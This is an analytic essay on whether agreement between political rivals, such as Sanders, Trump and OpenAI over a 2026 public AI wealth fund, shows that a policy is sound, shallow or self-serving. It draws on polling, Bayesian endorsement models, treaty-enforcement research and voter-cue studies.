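# When Political Rivals Agree on an AI Policy: What the Agreement Shows

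## What it means for rivals to agree on a policy

Political camps that oppose each other on most things sometimes support the same policy, and occasionally so do the companies that would have to obey it. This happened in the United States in the first week of June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest artificial intelligence companies into public hands. Three days later, President Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in the same companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and one of those companies, had already proposed a public wealth fund in April. Such a fund is owned by the public, and its investment returns go to citizens or public services.

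Political rivals may agree on an AI policy because it is sound, or only because it binds nobody and is therefore easy to support. Each backer may also expect a private gain at the expense of somebody outside the agreement. These explanations are easier to weigh once it is clear what the rivals agreed on, which in June 2026 was less than the headlines suggested.

### A diagnosis, a principle, an instrument, terms

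The June proposals were based on the diagnosis that AI would concentrate wealth and power to a dangerous degree. In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, an essay from that month, Saunders lists Sanders, Trump, Elizabeth Warren, Josh Hawley, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman among those who had come to believe this.

A principle is a claim about what ought to happen. Sanders stated his when he introduced the bill on 18 June, saying that if a public resource generates wealth, "the public should share in that wealth" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Many conservatives could agree with that principle, but someone can accept it and still deny that AI is a public resource.

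An instrument is the tool for carrying out the principle, such as a tax, a license, a ban or, in this case, a fund. People who share a diagnosis can want quite different instruments. Saunders sorts the June proposals into cash, ownership and jobs. Musk wanted the government to mail out checks, Altman had moved from favoring cash payments to favoring ownership shares, and polls suggested that much of the public would rather have work.

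Terms are the details of a policy that somebody can enforce, such as the rate, the payer, the penalty and the date. The central term of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is that the Treasury Secretary must hold 50 percent of each covered company's equity as soon as the company has paid the tax. The agreement did not extend to this term. Altman told Sanders that he too wanted the public to hold equity but could not support 50 percent, according to people cited in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). The remarks by Trump quoted in the same article include no percentage. OpenAI had described its own ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and The Decoder noted in April that the company had not explained how its fund would get its money. By July, OpenAI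 had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

Agreement usually gets harder as rivals move from diagnosing a problem to setting the terms of a policy, because each step rules something out. But two camps can agree on an instrument, or even on its terms, while disagreeing about why they want it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for seeking such agreements between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term ones. Saunders thinks Trump and Sanders have this kind of agreement. He says the left wants a fund that pays for public services, while the right wants one that mails checks and bypasses the state. That contrast is slightly too simple, because Sanders's office also proposes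 to start with checks, of more than $1,000 per person each year, and to add health care, education and housing if the fund grows.

### Who is doing the agreeing

Headlines about "bipartisan support" tend not to distinguish between voters, elected politicians, advocacy groups and the companies that would have to comply or pay. Agreement among some of these is stronger evidence than agreement among others. A voter gives up nothing by telling a pollster that she favors a policy. A public endorsement by a politician, party, group or firm at least leaves a record that others can compare with later votes, campaign spending or lobbying.

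Agreement is easiest to measure among voters. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8 percent thought it too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and must be wider for Republicans alone, so the Republican majority is thin.

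Other pollsters had found much the same concern earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a figure of 63 percent from a February survey. YouGov (2026) found the parties much closer together around the start of June, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying that AI was advancing too quickly. The pollsters used different samples and wordings, which alone might account for the gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Republicans became less likely to say this over the summer.

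Majorities of both parties' voters thought AI was moving too fast, though the Republican majority was narrow. Leaders of companies that build the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Trump opposed a slowdown on the ground that it would give China an advantage. When asked which party they trusted more on AI, 23 percent of respondents chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

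Agreement among voters can also weaken when the questions get more specific. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI and the protection of workers high priorities, with little difference between the parties. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment. These differences matter because any real slowdown would have to trade some of these goals against others. Similarly, a Fox News poll from December 2025 found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, but voters were split on who should regulate it, with 28 percent choosing the industry itself, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

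There is some evidence that voters agree on specific policy terms. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults just as Sanders introduced his bill. Some 81 percent said the government should be able to block the release of a risky AI system, including 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans. And 69 percent supported making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public fund, the term that Altman rejected. This support did not depend much on Sanders himself. Diamant (2026) reports in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* that Verasight randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question, and support was 64 percent in the version that named him as the backer. With a sample of that size, chance could account for part of the drop.

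Survey questions, however, don't expose respondents to the opposing campaign a real bill might face. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from CSAIP, a group that develops economic policies for AI, reports on 79 ideas tested with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read very short arguments for and against an idea and then had to choose a side, with no undecided option. Sixty-one of the 79 ideas still had more supporters than opponents, and job and training policies did significantly better than ownership schemes. These results are probably closer to an upper limit on support than a prediction of it, because CSAIP has policies of its own to promote and a sentence of opposing argument is far milder than the campaign an industry would fund against a real bill.

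Advocacy groups can agree more than their disputes suggest. Leading the Future, a political group with money from AI investors, and Public First Action, which is friendlier to state AI laws, have fought over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws on the same subject. According to an article on the website of the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, Public First Action's Carson would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach, so his dispute is over its terms. Leading the Future came to support one AI law after lawmakers changed it, but continued to oppose one of the lawmakers behind the earlier version.

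### Sound design, depth and binding

A policy has a sound design if it would work acceptably under the differing beliefs and values of the camps that back it. No camp has to think it is the best policy available. A public fund that is given shares in AI companies, for example, can be acceptable both to someone who expects the companies to boom and to someone who expects a crash, because the public would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund conflicts with the values of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who fears a fusion of corporate and government power and called the idea nationalization. Lichtenberg points out that if the government instead bought its stake, in firms that lose billions of dollars a year, the fund would amount to a bailout, and someone who expects a crash should then oppose it.

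A policy's depth is how far it makes those under it depart from what they would have done without it. The term comes from the study of treaties. In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that governments mostly comply with international agreements even though hardly anyone enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare the scholars to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, hears about as many mistakes at concerts as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, high compliance may mean only that governments promised little beyond what they already meant to do.

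Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the agreement with either the state of affairs when the parties signed or a projection of the existing trend, and they admit that both are crude. The choice can change how deep an agreement looks. A rule that cuts pollution by a tenth looks deep compared with the level at signing, but shallow compared with the trend if pollution was already falling at that rate.

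A binding policy has both depth, meaning that it calls for people to act differently than they otherwise would, and a penalty or other mechanism that makes them do so. A 150-mile-an-hour speed limit with ruinous fines has a penalty but no depth, because almost nobody would drive that fast anyway. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 has the opposite weakness. As written, it asked but did not require AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. That might be a real change for a company that would otherwise have released its model immediately, but nothing in the order made the company comply.

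Deeper agreements also need stronger penalties, and Downs and colleagues use a simple model to show why. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts, and as the cuts get deeper this temptation rises faster than the shared benefit. The countries can deter cheating only by threatening to go back to high tariffs for a while. In their example, a threat lasting two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to go back forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. An observer should therefore be suspicious of a demanding agreement without a serious penalty, whoever has signed it. Downs and colleagues add that a shallow agreement is not bad in itself and may do some good with little effort, but it is a mistake to treat its popularity as a sign that a deeper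 one would be equally popular.

### Where the readings come apart

Agreement between rivals could be a sign that a policy is well designed, that it asks too little, or that each backer gains from it. Each explanation predicts different results after the policy is announced, and four questions bring out the differences.

One way to test rivals' agreement on a policy is to see whether their support lasts once someone proposes a specific rate. Backers who endorsed the idea because it committed them to little should drift away, while those who thought it sound should mostly stay. The test is imperfect, since a person can sincerely want a fund and still think 50 percent is too much. Carbon dividends, which tax carbon and return the money to residents in equal payments, are a useful case because putting a price on carbon is the purpose of the policy.

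If a policy survives a change of government, that also suggests its design works for people with different beliefs and didn't just depend on the politics of the moment. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, has lasted for decades. But a policy like this can also last because people defend their payments, whether or not the system is well designed.

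The question most relevant to private gain is who pays. Economists use the term incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, which may not be the party that sends the money to the government. A firm that can pass a tax on to its customers has little reason to fight it, so its acceptance is very weak evidence of the tax's merits. Several countries have imposed digital services taxes on the revenue that large technology firms earn from users there, and in those cases it is possible to check where the money came from.

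Whether conduct changes is the hardest question to answer, because it depends on the same unobservable comparison as depth. For AI safety laws, the natural baseline is what companies were already doing when legislators passed the laws. But if a company adopts a safety practice a year before a law requires it, the law will seem to have had no effect, even though the company may have adopted the practice because it expected the law.

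## The view that agreement between opponents shows a policy is sound

People who trust bipartisan policies tend to reason that camps that disagree about nearly everything are unlikely to back the same bad idea. They can argue that support from a camp that normally dislikes such policies is good evidence that this one is better than most. They can also argue that a policy that people back for different reasons can survive when one of the reasons turns out to be wrong, and that people on the losing side of politics are more willing to accept a law that their own leaders helped to write.

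### What a surprising endorsement is worth

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modeled a rational decision maker who knows that advice can be wrong. He concluded that under reasonable conditions she should listen selectively to advisers who share her leaning, even if their advice is no easier to get or more pleasant to hear than anyone else's, because an adviser who recommends something against his own leaning has probably seen strong grounds for it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the model to three foreign policy decisions and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's recommendation could not.

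The same logic applies to a voter watching political camps. As a made-up example, suppose she gives a policy even odds of being sound. A friendly camp, which likes policies of this kind, endorses 90 percent of the sound ones and 70 percent of the unsound ones. A hostile camp endorses 30 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 sound and 100 unsound policies, the friendly camp endorses 90 and 70, so its support raises the chance that a policy is sound to 90 in 160, or about 56 percent. The hostile camp endorses 30 and 5, so its support raises the chance to 30 in 35, or about 86 percent.

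| Camp | Endorses if sound | Endorses if unsound | Chance of soundness after support | Chance of soundness after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Hostile | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

A refusal, unlike an endorsement, is more informative when it comes from the friendly camp. If that camp turns a policy down, the chance that the policy is sound drops to 25 percent. A refusal from the hostile camp lowers it only to 42 percent, because everyone expected that camp to refuse. This is why Calvert's decision maker may do well to consult her friends. Suppose she is 65 percent confident in a policy and will go ahead if her confidence stays above half. A refusal from the hostile camp lowers her confidence to about 58 percent, so she still goes ahead, but a refusal from the friendly camp lowers it to 38 percent, and she stops.

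How informative an endorsement is depends on how much more often the camp endorses sound policies than unsound ones, not on how rare its endorsements are. The hostile camp in the example is six times as likely to endorse a sound policy as an unsound one. If it endorsed 30 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones, its support would still be unusual, but it would raise the chance of soundness only to 60 percent. A party that occasionally backs its opponents' policies for reasons unrelated to their quality gives voters little evidence that those policies are sound.

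If the two camps judge independently, both will back 27 of the 100 sound policies and between three and four of the unsound ones, so a policy they both endorse has about an 89 percent chance of being sound. That is only three points higher than the chance given the hostile camp's support alone, so nearly all of the evidence comes from that camp's unexpected support.

But camps rarely judge independently, and they may rely on the same experts. If the hostile camp endorsed only policies that the friendly camp had also endorsed, the friendly camp's support would add no evidence, and the figure would go back to 86 percent. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a leader chooses between an aligned adviser whose information may be redundant and a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias.

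Shared motives weaken the evidence from agreement more than shared sources do. Both camps might, for example, want to please the majority of voters who think AI is moving too fast. Suppose that in one case out of ten, such a motive leads both camps to endorse the policy whether or not it is sound. The chance that a jointly endorsed policy is sound then falls from 89 percent to 72 percent, or to 65 percent if this happens in one case out of five. These motives may be respectable, but a joint endorsement that comes from them is not evidence of whether the policy would work.

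### Rivals as critics

The argument from information also concerns the facts that rivals uncover about each other's proposals. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts needs qualifying. In their setting, the parties give a decision maker information she can verify, so they can withhold facts but cannot invent them. A shrewd and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, because she can draw conclusions from what a party leaves out. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but even she can do well when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

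As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the central condition, all the facts come out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies might meet this condition for some facts. The companies would want people to know if the fund would leave them short of investment, and advocates of redistribution would want people to know if it would give the public worthless shares. When both groups have studied the same detailed bill and still endorse it, a voter can reasonably infer that neither has found anything disastrous from its own point of view.

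The economist Marco Battaglini obtained a related result in 2002 for advice that nobody can verify. If a decision involves several questions, and two experts' biases point in different directions, a decision maker can learn the truth by relying on each expert only where that expert's interests match her own. For example, a company that wants a small levy on AI profits may have no stake in how the government spends the money, and an organization that wants the money spent on job training may agree with the public about the size of the levy. The decision maker can then ask the company about the spending and the training organization about the size.

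These results are about parties who are still opposed, and agreement may mean that the opposition has stopped. If a policy shifts its burdens onto people outside the coalition, no party inside has a reason to mention it, so the condition for full disclosure fails. Research and publicity also cost money. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, an extra party can leave a listener worse off, because each party discloses less when it expects others to disclose. A joint endorsement is therefore stronger evidence if it follows real argument over the details than if the camps agreed from the start.

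### Voters and the insurance industry

A theory of rational listeners matters more if real voters pay attention to who supports what. The best-known evidence that they do comes from California, where voters faced five competing insurance measures on the ballot in November 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, trial lawyers sponsored one, the insurance industry two, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader another, and an insurance executive and a state legislator the fifth. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurers, who channeled some of it through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

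Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls, testing whether they knew what each measure would do and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on it. He compared the votes of three groups: well-informed people, people who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position, and people who knew neither. On Nader's measure, Proposition 103, the vote of those who knew neither differed from that of the well-informed group by about 49 percentage points, while the vote of those who knew little except the industry's position was within one point of it. Proposition 103 was the only one of the five measures to pass, with 51.1 percent of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*.

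Lupia's scoring gave people credit for leaving some answers blank, so some counted as well informed when they had only skipped questions. When only the answers people gave are scored, those who knew the industry's position were between 3 and 8 points away from the well-informed group across the five measures. Those who were neither well informed nor aware of the industry's position were between 11 and 36 points away. The pattern remains, but the match is less close than it was under Lupia's scoring.

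Lupia's study supports the view that voters can learn from a statement by a group whose interests they know, but it does not test whether agreement between rivals is a sign that a policy is good. The Californian interests were fighting each other, and the industry's position was useful because voters could treat it as a warning. Lupia also measured competence by whether badly informed people voted like well-informed ones, so the study does not show whether the well-informed voters chose a good policy.

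Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins raise a different doubt in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. They interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008, about half of those they approached, and asked about Proposition 7, which would have made utilities generate half of their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like people who knew basic facts about it. But most voters in every group, including the uninformed, cast a vote that matched their stated views on energy, and neither informed group did so more often than the uninformed. About 72 percent of the sample had college degrees, roughly twice the share in the city, so the "uninformed" may have understood more than the questions measured. Still, the study suggests that endorsements may help less than Lupia's comparison implies.

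One difficulty is that listeners have to trust the endorser. In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) describes a model from his work with McCubbins in which a speaker, who may be lying, tells a listener that one option is better or worse. If nothing else constrains the speaker, the listener will follow the advice only if she thinks that they probably have common interests and that there is some chance the speaker knows something she doesn't. The researchers also ran a telephone experiment with 1,464 people. They told some respondents that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons, and told others nothing. Lupia concludes that the host's influence depended on whether respondents thought he was knowledgeable and usually agreed with him, and that ideology mattered because people used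 it to judge those two things.

Support from a hostile camp is most informative when that camp dislikes this sort of policy but wants the same outcomes as the listener. A conservative voter may learn almost nothing from hearing that Bernie Sanders supports public ownership of AI companies, because she expects him to and does not share his aims. She would learn much more from Trump's support, provided she trusts his judgment. A left-wing voter who distrusts Trump might even count his support against the idea. When several camps support a policy, more listeners will find at least one endorser whom they trust and whose support they did not expect.

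### Different reasons for the same measure

The argument from robustness rests on the fact that the endorsers support a policy for different reasons, and doesn't depend on their being well informed. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with conflicting moral or religious doctrines accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements" need less common ground, because the parties don't have to agree even on principles.

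A policy that rivals support for different reasons might be sturdier, because it can still be justified if one of those reasons fails. Suppose one camp supports safety testing of AI systems because it worries about discrimination, and another because it worries about systems escaping human control. Suppose also that each worry has a 30 percent chance of looking mistaken in ten years. A law that rests on only one of them has a 30 percent chance of losing its justification. If either worry is enough to justify the law, and the two are independent, that chance falls to 9 percent.

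But the result reverses if the law needs both camps' support to survive. The chance that at least one of the two reasons fails is 51 percent, so a coalition in which every member is essential is more fragile than a single camp with a majority of its own. Which calculation applies depends partly on procedure. A program that legislators must renew each year needs its coalition each year, whereas a permanent law stays in force until enough people agree to repeal it, so it can survive losing one group of supporters. Both calculations also assume that the reasons are independent. If both camps support a public fund partly because they expect AI companies to become enormously profitable, a single crash would remove that reason for both. Whether widely backed laws last is a separate, historical question, and Alaska's Permanent Fund offers some evidence on it.

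The fullest application of Sunstein's idea to AI is *Bridging the Gap*, in which Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas address the researchers divided over present and long-term harms. They argue that incompletely theorized agreement suits these researchers because they cannot resolve their disagreement soon and have urgent problems to deal with in the meantime.

They sketch several policies that could attract both groups. Rules that encourage researchers to think about misuse before they publish would appeal to people worried about crime and disinformation now, and to people worried that anyone could later obtain powerful systems. Both groups could support limits on the military use of AI. They could also support limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people see and believe, one group to protect privacy and autonomy and the other to stop a future regime from making its own values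 permanent.

Stix and Maas also draw on the history of other technologies. In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set common standards for work on recombinant DNA, and opponents of missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals enough to influence the 1972 treaty limiting those defenses. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled publicly in 2003, and the field may have missed a chance to get politicians to take its responsible development seriously as a result. These three examples were chosen, and many other factors were involved in each, so they illustrate the benefits of cooperation but don't measure them. They also concern experts, and two groups of AI researchers are much closer to each other than Sanders and Trump are. Experts who agree on a policy may also be relying on much of the same evidence.

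Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements have drawbacks. Because the parties never examine why they agree, they may not know which new question will split them, and the agreement can break down suddenly. It is also a stopgap. Groups that rush into supporting one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led them both to prefer a different one, so their agreement may not mean they have found the best answer. A sloppy agreement may also settle on a broad principle, such as that companies should develop AI responsibly, instead of a specific policy, such as certifying products that pass particular safety tests. Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their principles without getting a policy.

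This last problem directly affects the argument from robustness. A vague principle is very robust because it commits people to so little that hardly any discovery could make them abandon it. So the argument is strongest when people accept the same specific terms for different reasons.

### Acceptance by the losing side

The third argument is that a law works better if the side that lost the political contest regards it as partly its own. That side's leaders have defended the law in public and would have to explain a change of mind. Its officials who have to administer the law are less likely to deliberately delay it. Companies deciding whether to invest in complying have less reason to wait for the next election.

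*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models part of this process. A policy maker wants to undertake a project of uncertain value and needs the approval of a parliament whose median member casts the deciding vote. She chooses an adviser who will find out what the project is worth and say whether he favors it. If she only wanted to learn, she would choose someone with exactly her own leaning, but to win the vote she may need someone closer to the doubtful median member.

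Suppose the unknown part of the project's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between minus 10 and plus 10. The policy maker leans toward the project by 4 points, so she wants it whenever the unknown part is above minus 4, which is 70 percent of the time. The median member leans against it by 5 points, so she will vote for it only if she expects the unknown part to be at least plus 5. An adviser who shares the policy maker's leaning recommends the project whenever the unknown part is above minus 4. The unknown part then averages plus 3, so his recommendation doesn't convince the median member. An adviser with no leaning recommends the project only when the unknown part is above zero. The average is then plus 5, just enough to win her vote. The drawback for the policy maker is that in 20 percent of cases the neutral adviser recommends against a project she would have wanted.

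The example shows why a government might sensibly give skeptics a say over its proposals. Their approval is more convincing to other skeptics because they withhold it more often. But the model only covers events up to the vote in parliament. The claim that losers will keep accepting the result goes beyond it and rests more on plausible reasoning than on evidence. Whether they do also depends on who endorsed the policy. A party leader can endorse a policy that many of the party's voters dislike, and the next leader may win votes by disowning it.

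People can be content with a bad law, but their acceptance still bears on whether a policy's design is sound, because the design has to suit the values of each camp that backs it, and a camp is a good judge of its own values. If conservatives say they can live with a particular public fund, that is close to direct evidence that the fund is compatible with their values. It is much weaker evidence about whether the fund would raise any money, because conservatives have no special authority on that question.

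### Endorsers who expect nothing to happen

The main objection to the argument from information is that its calculation holds only if the endorsers expect the policy to have effects. In the example, the hostile camp was careful because an unsound policy would damage something it cared about. If it thinks a policy will never change anything, it has no reason to be careful and can endorse the policy to get credit for being reasonable.

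Suppose the listener cannot tell whether a policy would have effects, and gives it even odds. Among policies that would have effects, the hostile camp endorses 30 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the unsound ones, as before. Among policies that would have none, it endorses 80 percent, sound or unsound. The camp's support now raises the chance that the policy is sound only from 50 to 56 percent, the same increase that the friendly camp's support produced. It also raises the chance that the policy would have no effects from 50 to 82 percent. The listener still learns something from the surprising endorsement, but mostly that the policy is probably harmless to the camp that endorsed it.

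Those who think agreement is a good sign can reasonably reply that it is often easier to find out whether a policy has enforceable terms than whether it is wise. A voter, or a journalist on her behalf, can read the bill. If its terms make clear that the policy would have effects, the camp's support is worth 86 percent again. A reader can still miss a rule that has a penalty but no depth, but reading the bill rules out many of the empty cases.

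A listener can also look at what a speaker gave up to make the endorsement. In Lupia's model, three outside forces can make a speaker credible even when the listener is unsure of his motives: a chance that somebody will check the statement, a penalty for lying, and a visible sacrifice required to speak. A senator who votes for a bill that her donors oppose has made such a sacrifice, as has a company that lobbies for a tax it will have to pay. A favorable remark to reporters requires little sacrifice. Credible speakers matter because rational voters without the right sort of information can vote for the option that leads to the outcome they like least, as Lupia (1991) found in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*.

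By these standards, the agreement of June 2026 was weak evidence for Sanders's bill. Sanders's support for his own bill was no surprise. Trump's and Altman's support for a public stake in AI companies was surprising, but neither endorsed the bill's 50 percent stake. At most, their support should make people somewhat more confident that some form of public stake could work.

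## The view that agreement shows a policy asks too little

Trump and Altman both spoke in favor of a public stake in AI companies before anyone had agreed how large it should be. A skeptic would say they could both support it because its size was unsettled. The easiest way to bring rivals together is to drop whatever would burden one of them, so a policy with support on every side may have lost its demanding parts. The best-developed version of this argument comes from research on treaties, which suit it because they generally bind only the governments that choose to join.

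### Why governments keep their promises

Political scientists call the scholars who played down enforcement the managerial school because these scholars see a broken treaty more as a problem to manage than an offense to punish. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) sets out much of their case. They expect clearer rules, technical help and better ways of settling disputes to fix most failures to comply. If they are right, governments could make far more ambitious treaties without adding stronger penalties.

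Downs and colleagues object that governments choose which treaties to sign. This creates a selection problem, because the treaties researchers can study differ systematically from the ones they want to know about. A government will seldom spend years negotiating a treaty it expects members to break, so we can learn very little from the good compliance record of existing treaties about harder ones that nobody has signed.

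Rare punishment is no better as evidence. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so a treaty with no recorded punishments might have an ineffective penalty or a very effective one.

A fairer test is how much treaties changed what their members were already going to do. Downs and colleagues looked at American arms control agreements since 1945 and found that the famous ones of the 1970s changed very little. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at the existing number and let both the United States and the Soviet Union add missiles on submarines. The second cut launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what the two governments had already planned.

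Later arms treaties fit the argument less well. The START agreement cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that deep agreements without penalties exist, but say START may be shallower than it looks because the Soviet system that built the weapons was disappearing. They may be right, but if a researcher can reclassify every demanding treaty without penalties as shallow, nothing could count against the theory.

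The rules on oil discharges from tankers at sea allow a cleaner comparison, because the terms changed while the problem stayed the same. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the discharges, and ships exceeded the limits by three to more than thirty times. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The managerial school uses the case to show the value of rules that are easy to check, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a spill in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues credit the detentions. Easier checking and the power to detain arrived together, so their effects cannot be separated, but the earlier limits had neither and achieved little.

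The broadest evidence comes from Downs and his colleagues, who studied the 50 multilateral environmental agreements in a United Nations register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action" that were too unclear to classify, and ten specified a sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or enforcement under domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for strength of enforcement and for depth, which they estimated from published accounts of how much members' behavior had changed since signing. The two scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

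The relationship is strong, though the measures are rough, as Downs says. The depth scores record the change that happened, not the change the text required, so they would include a fall in pollution caused by cheaper technology. They also don't show whether governments attach penalties to the agreements that require most of them or whether penalties make behavior change. Either explanation would be a problem for the view that penalties are irrelevant. But 35 of the 50 agreements are at or near the bottom of the enforcement scale, so the result depends heavily on the other 15.

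### When a regulated firm says yes

The selection problem also applies to companies and political parties, which choose what to endorse and often help to write it first. One important difference is that a legislature can bind a firm that fought the law to the end, so a domestic policy doesn't have to be shallow even if those it regulates wanted it to be. The firm still chooses whether to endorse the law, so the selection problem applies to its endorsement.

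Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a regulated firm endorses 10 percent of the binding rules that legislators propose and 90 percent of the non-binding ones. Someone who started with even odds that a rule binds should lower that to 10 percent if the firm endorses it and raise it to 90 percent if the firm refuses. Even a reader who has studied the bill and is 90 percent sure that it binds should drop to 50 percent when the firm endorses it, and should probably reread the bill.

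The same endorsement can also be evidence that people can live with the policy. Suppose the firm could live with all of the non-binding rules but only 20 of the binding ones, and that it endorses no rule it couldn't live with. Before the firm endorses a given rule, there is a 60 percent chance that it could live with it. Afterwards that is certain, while the chance that the rule binds has fallen from 50 to 10 percent. People who cite the firm's support as proof of a workable compromise are leaving out the fall in the chance that the rule binds.

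A second endorsement may strengthen the evidence that a rule is binding, depending on how often the endorser backs non-binding rules. Suppose an advocacy group judges independently of the firm and endorses 90 percent of binding rules and 30 percent of non-binding ones. The firm and the group would both back 9 of the 100 binding rules and 27 of the others, so a rule with both endorsements would have a 25 percent chance of being binding. If the group backed only 5 percent of the non-binding rules, the chance would be 67 percent. Agreement is therefore most reassuring when it includes someone who regularly rejects weak policies. Politicians who want an achievement before an election are unlikely to do that.

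Real firms do not always support weak rules and oppose strict ones. Some endorse strict rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. Their support would then be a better sign that a rule constrains firms, but not that the rule is good. Others oppose a harmless rule because they expect legislators to tighten it later.

### Low prices and vague words

A policy can ask little by requiring roughly what people were going to do anyway, as the arms agreements of the 1970s did, or by setting a penalty they can easily accept. Downs suggests that governments took the second course with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar treaty on trade barriers. Political leaders mostly gained from open trade, but they knew that in a bad recession they might want to protect an industry at home. It therefore suited all of them to have penalties high enough to discourage routine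 cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. Outsiders have trouble seeing that such policies ask little, because a specific number looks demanding to anyone who doesn't know what would have happened without it.

The other way is to word a policy so loosely that each party can read its own wishes into it. The two schools agree that this happens. Chayes and Chayes write that drafters often cover an unresolved issue with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean", and Downs thinks negotiators often do so deliberately, to get credit for an agreement they could not otherwise have reached. He proposes telling innocent ambiguities from deliberate ones by whether the drafters can settle the question once it comes up. They should be able to do so fairly easily if they failed to foresee it, but if they left it vague because they disagreed, they will still disagree.

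Vague wording is not always a weakness. Chayes and Chayes note that the North Atlantic Treaty commits its members in very general terms and has proved durable, and that detailed rules create loopholes. But general language works best where the parties trust whoever will apply it, and political rivals usually don't.

*The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (Edelman 1985, first published in 1964) offers an explanation of why the public might be content with a law that changes little. Edelman, a political scientist, distinguishes between wanting resources, such as goods or the freedom to act, and wanting symbols, which reassure people that somebody is dealing with a threat. Organized groups with a definite stake, such as regulated companies, keep watching how officials apply a law after it passes. A larger and less organized public may see the announcement, feel reassured and stop paying attention.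 The same law can then satisfy both groups, with the companies keeping the resources. No one has to be lying, because officials also like to believe their work protects people.

If Edelman is right, a weak policy can do more harm than Downs and colleagues allow, because it can use up the public demand that might have produced a stronger one.

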